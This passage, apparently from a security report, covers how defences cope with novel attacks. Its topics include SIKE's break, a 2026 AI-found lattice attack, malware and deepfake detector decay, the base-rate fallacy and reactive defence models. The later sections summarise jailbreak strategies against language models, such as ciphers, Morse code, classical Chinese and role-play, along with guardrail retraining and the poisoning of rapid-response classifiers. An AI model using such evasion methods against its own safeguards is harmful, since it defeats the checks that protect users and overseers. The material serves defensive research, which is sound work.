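Castryck and Decru used those extra points, together with a 1997 theorem unrelated to codebreaking, to check guesses about part of the path. In the smallest version of SIKE, one of the two people's keys is a path of 137 steps with about three choices at each step, so there are roughly 2^217 possible paths. If an attacker can check each step separately, about 411 checks are enough. The real attack is somewhat more complicated, but it broke the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core and the largest in about 21 hours.

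SIKE's reduction was still correct. It showed that breaking SIKE required finding the path *given the extra points*, which turned out to be easy. The attack did not solve the more general problem of finding a path without them.

Specialists had some warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the extra points to break modified versions of the scheme, though not SIKE itself. A cautious designer might have taken this as a reason not to publish the points, even without knowing how an attack on SIKE would work.

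### The 2026 attack on structured lattices

NIST's main post-quantum standards, published in 2024, are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. They rely on versions of a problem called learning with errors. Take a table of random numbers A, a secret list of numbers s and a list of small random errors e, and publish A along with:

b = A·s + e (mod q)

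Without the errors, anyone could find s with ordinary algebra. With them, finding s appears to be very hard.

If s has 512 numbers, an ordinary table A has 512 × 512 = 262,144 independent entries. The smallest version of ML-KEM instead builds a "structured" table from only 1,024 numbers, repeated in a regular pattern. This makes the scheme faster and the keys smaller, but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore the pattern.

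In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, that does exploit the pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as:

n^(poly(k) · log n)

The structured table consists of blocks of size n, and the rank k sets the number of blocks. If k stays fixed, the table's size grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. For example, n^(log₂ n) is 2^64 when n is 256 and only 2^81 when n is 512.

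The formula leaves out constants that can be huge. If a constant multiplied the exponent by 20, 2^64 would become 2^1,280. The review group, a new panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far less computation and are already impractical. The new algorithm's advantage also appears only as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256 and increase k for extra security.

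NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. The review group agrees that the standards still stand, but it expects the attack to improve and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten practical systems. It also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

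According to Newsroom America, Anthropic says its result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. But the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, finds it reassuring that AI companies have been attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and this is the best they found. Both reactions are reasonable. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on an ordinary computer, and none on unstructured lattices. But failed attempts are useful evidence only if others know how much effort went into them. The review group therefore asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each.

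### Safety margins

Designers usually make a cipher stronger than the best known attack requires, so that it can survive better attacks. AES uses ten rounds with a 128-bit key. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an improved attack on a weakened version of AES. The attack covers only seven of the ten rounds and needs 2^105 chosen messages, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

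The same announcement included an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme in NIST's competition. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2^150 to 2^108, and the number for HAWK-1024 fell from 2^288 to 2^182. Both are still impractical to break. But NIST's lowest security level corresponds to about 2^143 operations, so HAWK-512 no longer had the strength its designers had promised, and they withdrew the scheme.

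A security margin works well when attacks improve gradually, as they did against HAWK and AES. It would not have protected SIKE, because the attack's running time grew so slowly with key size that the attack broke even the largest version within a day.

### Backup schemes

A hybrid key exchange protects against the complete failure of one scheme. Two computers use two schemes to agree on two separate keys, then feed both keys into a function that produces the final key. An attacker who breaks only one scheme cannot work out the final key. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they paired it with an elliptic-curve scheme, so the 2022 attack on SIKE did not by itself expose that traffic.

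If each of two schemes had a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But failures often have a common cause. A quantum computer would break any elliptic-curve scheme, so the usual hybrid would be protected only by its post-quantum half. Two lattice schemes could fall to the same mathematical advance. The review group therefore recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardise more such schemes even if they are less efficient.

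The loss in efficiency can be large. Classic McEliece, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, has public keys of at least 261,000 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for the smallest version of ML-KEM. New attacks on it are also possible. Keyfactor, a security company, describes an August 2026 result that efficiently distinguishes McEliece public keys from random noise, though this has no immediate effect on the scheme's security.

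Hybrids may already be useful against an attack that the public can't examine. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice results.

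Neither government named the affected ciphers. Valsorda infers from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while 384-bit curves and RSA might be safe for now. If that's right, ML-KEM still protects connections that combine it with a 256-bit curve. Valsorda notes that the NSA now explicitly allows this hybrid, which it previously advised against.

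Organisations can also prepare to switch schemes quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines "crypto agility" as the ability to replace algorithms without losing security or interrupting operations. This reactive defence works reasonably well for signatures, since an organisation can stop accepting signatures from the old scheme once somebody learns to forge them. But switching schemes can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and will decrypt later. SMBlog notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, so its encryption has to withstand attacks that people may discover decades from now.

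### Attacks outside the definition

In the security game, the attacker sees only messages and their encryptions. On a real chip, the time and electricity used for encryption can depend on the key. Side-channel attacks use this kind of information.

Decrypting an ElGamal message, for example, involves raising a number to a secret power. A simple program goes through the secret one binary digit at a time, squaring a running result at every digit and doing an extra multiplication when the digit is 1. For the secret 1011, it does the extra multiplication at the first, third and fourth digits. An attacker who can spot those multiplications in the chip's power use can read off the secret without solving the hard mathematical problem that ElGamal relies on.

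In 2023 and 2024, researchers found a similar weakness in some programs for Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. The programs used a division whose duration depended on secret data, and the researchers recovered keys from small devices within hours. Developers rewrote the calculation so that its timing no longer depended on the secret, which also stops untried timing attacks on that step.

If the reduction is sound, an unknown attacker must therefore solve the underlying problem, exceed the computing limit or exploit something the definition leaves out. Defenders of image classifiers and chatbots are in a much weaker position, because they usually can't define the attack space well enough to prove anything similar. But a reduction doesn't show how likely the underlying problem is to be solved. In June 2022, SIKE had a valid reduction and a long record of failed attacks, yet it was broken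 on an ordinary computer the next month.

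## Can a detector recognise an attack it has never seen?

A cipher can't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, so organisations also use detectors to look for attacks in progress. Detectors can recognise some attacks that are new to them, mainly those that leave the same traces as attacks their developers knew about. A detector that flags everything unusual can catch a wider range of new attacks, but when attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms may be false.

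### Signatures and anomalies

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two main types of detector. A signature detector stores patterns that its designers consider signs of an attack, such as a string of bytes from a known virus, and raises an alarm when something matches one of them. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a user, program or network, and raises an alarm when behaviour departs from it.

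One kind of anomaly detector watches the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Suppose a program normally makes five requests in this order: open, read, read, write, close. The detector stores each run of three:

- open, read, read
- read, read, write
- read, write, close

If an attacker takes over the program and uses it to start another one, the detector might record "read, read, execute". That sequence isn't on the list, so the detector raises an alarm, even if nobody has used this attack before. A signature detector would catch the attack only if its designers had stored a pattern that happened to match.

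A more general signature catches more variants of an attack, but it also matches more harmless behaviour. Axelsson reports that in a large test for DARPA, the detection rates of signature detectors fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. Their false-alarm rates didn't rise, but Axelsson suspects this was because the testers introduced new attacks without varying the ordinary traffic.

Many newer detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless behaviour. Their developers hope the classifiers will learn what attacks have in common, including attacks that don't exist yet.

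### Testing malware detectors in time order

Researchers often test a malware classifier by shuffling their collection of programs, training on one part and testing on the rest. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, point out that this lets the classifier train on programs newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family first appeared in 2016, a shuffled training set will probably contain some of its members, which makes the others easy to recognise. A classifier built in 2014 would have seen none of them.

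Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, which is close to estimates of the real share. They tested two well-known detectors. DREBIN looks at features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid looks at how the app's functions call one another. The score was:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the detector flags.

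| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

DREBIN's score fell by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half when they were tested in time order. The last row shows how an unrealistic share of malware can hide this problem. If 90% of the apps are malware, a detector that flags every app has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.95, and DREBIN's 0.94 is no better.

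The choice of dates also matters. Pendlebury and colleagues found that a neural network with the same inputs as DREBIN was more durable, scoring 0.64 against DREBIN's 0.58. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) averaged results over different starting dates, with scores of 0.72 for DREBIN and 0.70 for a neural network version of it.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Six kinds of classifier that examined apps without running them averaged F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.92 on apps from the training period. The averages fell to 0.39 to 0.44 on apps from soon after that period, and to 0.28 to 0.36 on later apps. Scores on the apps from soon after training varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.3.

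These classifiers could still partly recognise new malware. Even in the far-future test, they gave a randomly chosen malicious app a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate one 80% to 85% of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the fall in F1 may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off. Legitimate apps also change over time, so a classifier can fail because an old sign of malware has become common in ordinary software, even if attackers make no deliberate effort to evade it.

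The decay is sometimes much milder. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a test in which the F1 of EMBER, a standard detector, fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. The F1 of AsmRAG, which looks for known malware whose code does similar things, fell from 0.968 to 0.951.

Detectors that use language models to reason about what an app does also seem to stay accurate for longer. *Moirae* (2026) reports accuracy of about 87% to 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector trained on older apps fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. *MARD* (2026) kept its F1 above 0.84 over five years. But the language models probably learned from text written after 2021, which may describe the malware in the tests. If so, these systems also had information that wouldn't have been available when the malware was new. Moirae still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, largely because some malicious behaviour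 starts only under particular conditions and didn't appear when Moirae ran the apps.

### Deepfakes from new generators

Deepfake detectors face a similar problem whenever a company releases a new image, voice or video generator. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. They tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium. The detectors had AUROCs of 87% to 100% on the tests their developers had used, but only 43% to 63% on the 2024 material.

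This collection is probably harder than an average sample of online media, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. But it seems a fair test of the cases where someone would want a detector.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They took 271 real clips of people speaking to an audience, a camera or an interviewer, wrote a description of each, and used seven recent video generators to make matching fakes. They then tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos with faces altered by software. The table gives AUROCs from both studies.

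| Detector | Medium | Earlier test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 96% | 63% |
| AASIST | Audio | 100% | 43% |
| UFD | Images | 94% | 56% |
| DFD-FCG | Video | 94% | 50% |
| GenD-PE | Video | 90% | 70% |

GenD-PE was the best of the nine detectors Shykula and colleagues tested. Another detector, Effort, scored only 14% on videos from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

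Volunteers did little better, recognising 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% of those in an earlier collection. They recognised only 25% of the fakes from one generator, LTX 2.3, when it started from a frame of the real video. They also called 24% of the real clips fake, so they apparently couldn't tell these fakes from real clips. GenD-PE scored 81.5% on the same fakes, so it was using traces that people can't see.

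Retraining a detector on new fakes helps, but it doesn't always help with new fakes from other generators. Shykula and colleagues retrained the detector GenD-PE on videos from the generator HunyuanVideo. Its score rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine, but stayed at about 70% on Kling and fell from 86.5% to 67% on one type of LTX video. When they retrained it on LTX videos instead, its average score across all the generators fell.

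Chandra and colleagues retrained their nine detectors on 60% of the 2024 material and tested them on the rest. AASIST's score rose from 43% to 91%, although two of the three image detectors hardly improved. The test material came from the same year as the training material, and probably from many of the same generators, so the test shows how well a detector can learn to recognise known kinds of fake, but not how well it would do on next year's fakes.

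### Training on shared traces

A detector can do much better if its developers work out what different fakes have in common. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that most recent generators produce a compressed description of a picture, then use a network called a decoder to turn it into pixels. Decoders leave faint traces in their output, whatever the picture shows.

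To teach a detector these traces, the researchers compress a real video frame I and decode it again, which gives a nearly identical frame I′. They then put back the original pixels in a random region:

twin = M · I + (1 − M) · I′

Here M is 1 where the original pixels are restored and 0 elsewhere. The researchers label this twin as fake and train the detector on it alongside the original. Because the two frames differ only in the decoder's traces, the detector can't rely on anything else, such as the lighting or the person's identity, to tell them apart. The researchers make a second kind of twin by blending an altered copy of a frame into the original, which imitates the seams in older face swaps.

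TwinD was trained on both kinds of twin and on the FaceForensics++ fakes. Its AUROC averaged 96.3% over 19 collections and was 95.8% on DF26, whose generators were all absent from its training data. Versions trained only on twins still averaged 94.3%. The best earlier face detector scored 69.7% on DF26. A general detector of AI-made images scored 87.6% on DF26, but only 30.8% on another recent collection.

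This is strong evidence that a detector can recognise fakes from unfamiliar generators. But Yermakov and colleagues already knew how recent generators worked, and a future generator might not leave the same traces. Also, none of the forgers in the test was trying to fool TwinD. Detectors of adversarial images looked similarly good until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source deepfake detectors, and proposes a detector that its owner keeps updating.

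### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

Anomaly detection doesn't depend on new attacks resembling old ones. The main objection to it is that too many harmless events are also unusual.

Suppose one event in 100,000 is an attack. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, it will correctly flag the one attack 99% of the time, and it will also flag about 1,000 harmless events. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

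P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Catching every attack would barely change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would make about half the alarms real.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare attacks are when judging whether an alarm is real. Axelsson considered a small office with 100,000 events and two attacks a day. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, staff get about 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of alarms are real. Studies of power stations and factories suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false.

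Axelsson therefore set a target of one false alarm per 100,000 events, with at least 70% of attacks detected. Two statistical anomaly detectors raised false alarms at at least ten times the target rate. The best signature detector came close to the target. A system that learned the normal order of programs' requests also came close, though only in one study of nine programs.

The problem is much smaller where attacks are common. If 10% of apps are malware, about 92% of alarms will be correct for the detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. A second detector can also check the first one's alarms. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the 1,000 false alarms fall to about 10, while the chance of catching the attack falls only from 99% to 98%. In practice, the benefit may be smaller because the same odd but harmless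 event may set off both detectors.

### Why companies rarely used anomaly detection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine-learning anomaly detectors were so rarely used on real networks after years of promising research. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspicious. Normal traffic also varies so much that harmless oddities turn up constantly.

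Mistakes are also a bigger problem for a detector than for an online shop, which loses little by recommending the wrong book. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Even when an alarm correctly flags something unusual, the analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful. Researchers also had little realistic data for testing, partly because network records contain private information.

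Sommer and Paxson still thought machine learning could be useful, but advised researchers to aim each detector at a specific kind of attack. This makes false alarms easier to control but gives up some of the ability to catch attacks nobody has thought of.

### Attackers who look normal

An attacker who knows what a detector classifies as normal can try to imitate it. In the example of the program that opens, reads and writes, the detector records the order of the requests but not which files they involve. If an attacker gets the program to read a private file and write it somewhere public, the program still makes its usual requests in the usual order, so the detector raises no alarm.

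If the detector keeps learning, the attacker can also change what counts as normal. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when uploads exceed the previous week's by more than 20%. An attacker who increases them by 15% a week will never set it off, and after ten weeks uploads will be four times as large. A detector that stops learning avoids this trick but goes out of date, as the malware classifiers did.

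In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffman (2021) argues that protecting a detector from deception can make it worse at finding new threats. For example, researchers found that a commercial antivirus program strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files, and that adding those strings to malware got it past the program. The developer could train the program to ignore such clues, but they are often useful for telling ordinary malware from legitimate software. Li and colleagues' detector likewise caught far less ordinary malware after they extended its MalGuise training.

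One partial remedy is a "monotonic" classifier, which counts only signs of harm. Adding innocent material can't lower its suspicion score, so the kind of padding Lowd and Meek used on spam filters doesn't work. An attacker can still try to hide the harmful parts, and the classifier is less accurate overall because it can't use signs that a file is harmless. Hoffman reports that Microsoft's antivirus service runs three monotonic classifiers alongside other defences.

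Antivirus companies can also run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. Hoffman says that laboratory attacks on malware classifiers rarely threaten real systems, because the altered malware stops working or another tool catches it. But a company that tunes its detector mainly to catch common criminals may leave a government customer exposed to a skilled attacker who has studied that detector.

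## When is reacting to known attacks good enough?

Reacting to known attacks is good enough when no single attack is ruinous, the defender notices attacks, and the defender can move resources to the weak spot before losses build up. A defender in that position may not need to predict attacks at all. Under roughly those conditions, a simple reactive strategy provably does about as well as the best fixed defence, and it can do much better than a plan based on a wrong guess about what attackers want.

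### The intruder's profit

The proof comes from Barth and colleagues, whose defender spreads a fixed budget over the edges of a network according to how often intruders have used each one. Each point in the network is something an intruder can take over, such as a web server, and taking it over earns a reward. Spending money on an edge never closes it, but makes it more expensive to cross. An intruder who takes path a when the defender has chosen allocation d earns:

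profit(a, d) = Σ reward(v) − Σ d(e)/w(e)

The intruder earns a reward for each point v it reaches and incurs a cost for each edge e on its path. The defender spends d(e) on edge e, and the edge's attack surface w(e) measures how hard it is to defend. Doubling w(e) halves the cost that each dollar the defender spends on the edge imposes on the intruder.

Suppose a web server is worth $2,000 to an intruder and the database behind it $6,000, and the defender's spending adds $2,000 to the intruder's cost of breaking into each. An intruder who stops at the web server makes nothing, while one who goes on to the database makes $8,000 − $4,000 = $4,000 in total.

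The game has many rounds. In each round the defender divides the budget, the intruder sees the division and picks a path, and the defender then learns which edges the path used, but not the rewards. The intruder can use any strategy, good or bad.

After s attacks, the defender gives each known edge a share of the budget in proportion to this weight:

weight(e) = (1 + √(2 ln k / (s + 1)))^(n(e)/w(e))

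Here k is the number of edges the defender has seen and n(e) is the number of attacks that used edge e. The part in brackets shrinks as the defender sees more attacks. With 100 known edges of attack surface 1, it is about 1.9 after ten attacks and 1.1 after 1,000, so each later attack shifts less of the budget. A consistent pattern still matters, since after 1,000 attacks an edge with 30 more attacks than another gets about 16 times as much of the budget.

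### How soon the guarantee becomes useful

Barth and colleagues compare this defender with one who picks a fixed allocation in advance. For any sequence of T attacks, the intruder's average profit per round is higher against the reactive defender by at most:

B √(ln|E| / 2T) + B (ln|E| + m) / T

Here B is the budget, |E| is the number of edges in the whole network, and m is the average of 1/w(e). The table gives the limit for a budget of 1 and a network of 100 edges, each with an attack surface of 1.

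| Attacks | Highest excess profit per attack | Highest excess profit in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 157 |

With a budget of 1, no allocation can add more than 1 to the cost of an attack, so no two allocations can differ by more than 1 per round. The limit of 1.04 after ten attacks would therefore hold even if the reactive defender had done nothing. After 1,000 attacks, the gap between the reactive defender and the best fixed plan is at most about 5% of the budget per round.

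A small company might suffer ten serious break-ins in a decade, while a large email provider might face ten attacks in a fraction of a second. The theorem is much more useful to the email provider, as long as it can adjust its defences that often.

The size of the network has little effect on the limit, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of edges. Increasing the number of edges from 100 to 10,000 raises the limit after 1,000 attacks only from 0.054 to 0.078. Having many ways in is therefore not enough for an attacker to defeat a reactive defender.

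The theorem sets a high standard in one way, because it covers every fixed allocation, including the one that turns out best for the attacks that happened, which nobody could reliably pick in advance. Barth and colleagues add that the result is much the same against a planner who may revise the allocation a fixed number of times.

But the planner in this model can only spend its budget on individual edges. It can't buy something like a memory-safe language, which makes many edges harder to cross at once, including edges nobody has attacked. The theorem therefore shows that reaction is a good way to divide a budget among separate weak spots, but not that it beats a design that removes them.

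The guarantee is also much slower if the intruder cares about return on investment, meaning total rewards divided by total costs. To ensure that the return is no more than (1 + α) times what it would be against the best fixed plan, the theorem needs this many attacks:

T ≥ [ (13/√2) (1 + 1/α) W ]² ln|E|

W is the total attack surface of the edges that touch the intruder's starting point. With 100 edges, two of which touch that point, the return is guaranteed to be at most double after about 6,200 attacks. If all 100 edges touch it, the guarantee takes about 16 million attacks. These are worst cases, and the reactive defender can catch up far sooner.

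### Guessing what the attacker wants

In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, the intruder starts at the centre of a star-shaped network, and each edge leads to a different point. All the edges are equally hard to defend, and only one point is worth anything to the intruder, but the defender doesn't know which.

Suppose there are 100 edges, the budget is $100,000 and the prize is worth $50,000. A planner with no idea where the prize is can do little better than spend $1,000 on each edge, which leaves the intruder a profit of $49,000 from every attack. A planner who spends everything on the wrong edge does even worse, because the intruder keeps the full $50,000. Only a planner who knows where the prize is can spend the full $100,000 on the right edge and make the attack unprofitable.

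The reactive defender has spent nothing when the intruder first attacks, and so loses the full $50,000. That attack reveals the edge, and the defender spends the whole budget on it because it knows of no other. From the second round on, the reactive defender does as well as the planner who knew everything.

The intruder could attack worthless points to draw the defender's budget away from the real target. The theorem covers this too, because it holds for any sequence of attacks, and the intruder gains nothing in a round spent on a decoy.

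A planner can also know exactly what everything is worth and still misjudge the intruder's aims. Barth and colleagues describe a defender with a budget of 9 and two targets, worth 1 and 10. If the intruder wants the largest profit, the best plan is to spend all 9 on the larger target, which limits the profit from attacking either one to 1. If the intruder wants the highest return on investment, this plan fails, because the smaller target costs nothing to attack and so offers an infinite return. The reactive defender uses the same rule in both cases.

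Real intruders may also overlook good targets. Suppose a software company finds five equally serious flaws in its product. A planner would divide the effort equally among them, while a reactive defender would concentrate on any that criminals were using. That saves money as long as the criminals don't find the others.

### The conditions behind the theorem

The star example works because the company survives the first attack. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive defence is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, since the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned. They have in mind losses such as stolen credit card numbers, which are regrettable but don't end the business.

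The defender must also be able to move the budget without much loss. A security team can switch its effort from firewall rules to database access within a day. A bank that has issued millions of cards with a flawed chip can't reallocate the money it spent on them, and KataGo's developers can't update copies that other people have already downloaded.

Reactive defence also requires the defender to see the attacks. An intruder who copies encrypted messages today and decrypts them in ten years gives the defender nothing to react to. Barth and colleagues therefore advise companies to spend money on monitoring and a testing lab that lets them release patches quickly.

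The model also measures the intruder's profit instead of the defender's losses, on the assumption that intruders whose profits fall will go elsewhere. This seems reasonable for spammers and card thieves, but less so for a foreign government or a terrorist, who may keep attacking at a loss. In the model, an attacker willing to pay always gets through.

### When it pays to wait

Barth and colleagues' defender has a fixed budget, but a company also has to decide how much to spend before anything has gone wrong. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) argue that it can be rational to leave known weaknesses open until attackers show which ones matter.

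In their model, a company faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a separate defence against each. In every round the attacker uses the cheapest attack that is still open, if it is profitable. The attacker knows exactly what each attack costs, but the company has only estimates. The company's assets are worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs it $25,000.

With perfect estimates, the company buys 11 defences at the start and suffers no attacks. When the estimates are uncertain, the result depends on whether it can buy more defences later.

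| Uncertainty | Can the company add defences later? | Defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (1) | No | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| Moderate (1) | Yes | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High (4) | No | 0 | 100% | None |
| High (4) | Yes | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high (8) | No | 0 | 100% | None |
| Very high (8) | Yes | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At moderate uncertainty, the company that can wait suffers more than twice as many attacks, which costs it an extra $925 per round on average. It still gets a better return because it doesn't pay for defences against attacks that nobody would have used.

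More surprisingly, being able to react later encourages preparation when uncertainty is high. A company with only one chance to invest buys no defences, because it can't tell which are worth having. A company that can add more later buys some at the start, because it can cheaply correct a wrong guess.

Payment cards are Böhme and Moore's main example. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But they didn't foresee how quickly criminals would switch to using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and buying things online or by phone. Many banks later issued devices that check a customer's PIN for online payments. The banks could wait to see where fraud moved before responding because each fraud was small compared with their assets. In the model, too, each attack costs the company only 2.5% of what it owns.

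Waiting is less attractive when defences need a large initial investment. When Böhme and Moore added such costs to their model, the company bought more defences at the start when uncertainty was moderate. However, they count only the company's own losses. A hijacked computer may do its owner little harm while it sends spam to millions of other people, so waiting can be rational for the company but bad for everyone else.

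### Learning a jailbreak from one example

A reactive defender does much better if it can learn to recognise a whole attack method from one example. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*, using six jailbreaking strategies against language models. For each strategy, the defender saw one successful example. A second language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it that made other harmful requests, and the researchers trained a classifier on these and ordinary prompts.

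This cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks that used the same strategy, and more than 15-fold on variants the defender hadn't seen. For example, one strategy hid requests in a simple cipher, and its variant used Morse code. Most of the reduction came from the imitations. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12% without them and about 1.3% with all 1,000. The improved classifier refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before.

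Another method, which used fewer resources, had a language model write text-matching rules to block the example and its imitations. It also did well against the original strategies but much less well against the variants. Matching the example's wording therefore protects against a narrower range of attacks than training a model on many versions of the example.

However, Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method might exploit it, and that this needs more research. They also assume the defender can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards.

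*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for updating a guardrail, a small model that screens prompts and replies, in a real product at the Chinese security company Sangfor. Once staff have confirmed a new threat and collected at least 30 examples, the system writes about 4,000 training samples, checks them, retrains the guardrail and tests it. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did it all.

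Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the samples are weak in such languages. Staff then took over.

The table shows F1 scores (out of 100) for six of the threats. Three disguised familiar requests, and the other three involved harmful content the guardrail had never learned to recognise.

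| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

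Each update worked very well against the threat that prompted it, and the guardrail kept nearly all of its earlier gains. The updates also helped against other researchers' versions of the same three disguises. They gave little protection against new threats, but the guardrail recovered quickly once it was updated for them. Five rounds of updates raised its score on mathematical symbols by only 11 points, and then a single round aimed at that threat added 28.

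The system also has to find the threats. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that looks for prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. In Ming and colleagues' tests, it adapted to the disguised requests, but its detector never flagged either kind of misinformation, which reads like ordinary text. Sangfor's own system looks for clusters of messages with unfamiliar meanings and relies on staff and customers to report the threats it misses.

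Attackers usually fail several times before they succeed, and these failures are useful evidence. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) notes that most defences keep no information from the attacks they block or miss, and proposes one that learns from the attacks it encounters. If this works, a defender could sometimes respond before an attack does any harm.

Learning from attackers also gives them some influence over the defence, as Nelson and colleagues' attack on spam filters showed. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers who get doctored examples into a Rapid Response system can make its classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each threat partly for this reason, even though it slows the response.

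### What counts as recovering

A defender who reacts quickly but fails completely against every new attack may suffer too much damage before each reaction takes effect. Dai and colleagues, in their 2024 position paper, define resilience as limiting both the initial failure and how long it lasts.

Suppose a new attack appears. Let K be the set of attacks that existed before it, and K′ the same set with the new attack added. M is the model in use when the attack appears, M⁺ is the updated model after a recovery time Δt, and L is the error rate under attack. The defence is resilient if:

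- L(M, K) ≤ δ_k, so the model already resists the old attacks
- L(M, K′) ≤ δ_u, so it has some resistance to the new one
- L(M⁺, K′) ≤ δ_k, so after the recovery time it resists the new attack as well as the old ones
- the error rate on ordinary inputs never exceeds a separate limit, δ_c

The limit for new attacks, δ_u, can be higher than the limit for known ones, δ_k, because resisting an unfamiliar attack is harder.

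The company's tuned defence failed against a new attack 90% of the time, and its general one failed 20% of the time. If δ_u is 20% and δ_k is 1%, the tuned defence breaks the limit for new attacks, however quickly the engineers retune it. The general defence meets that limit but fails the other limits unless somebody improves it. To be resilient, the company would need a defence that starts out general and that its engineers can quickly tune.

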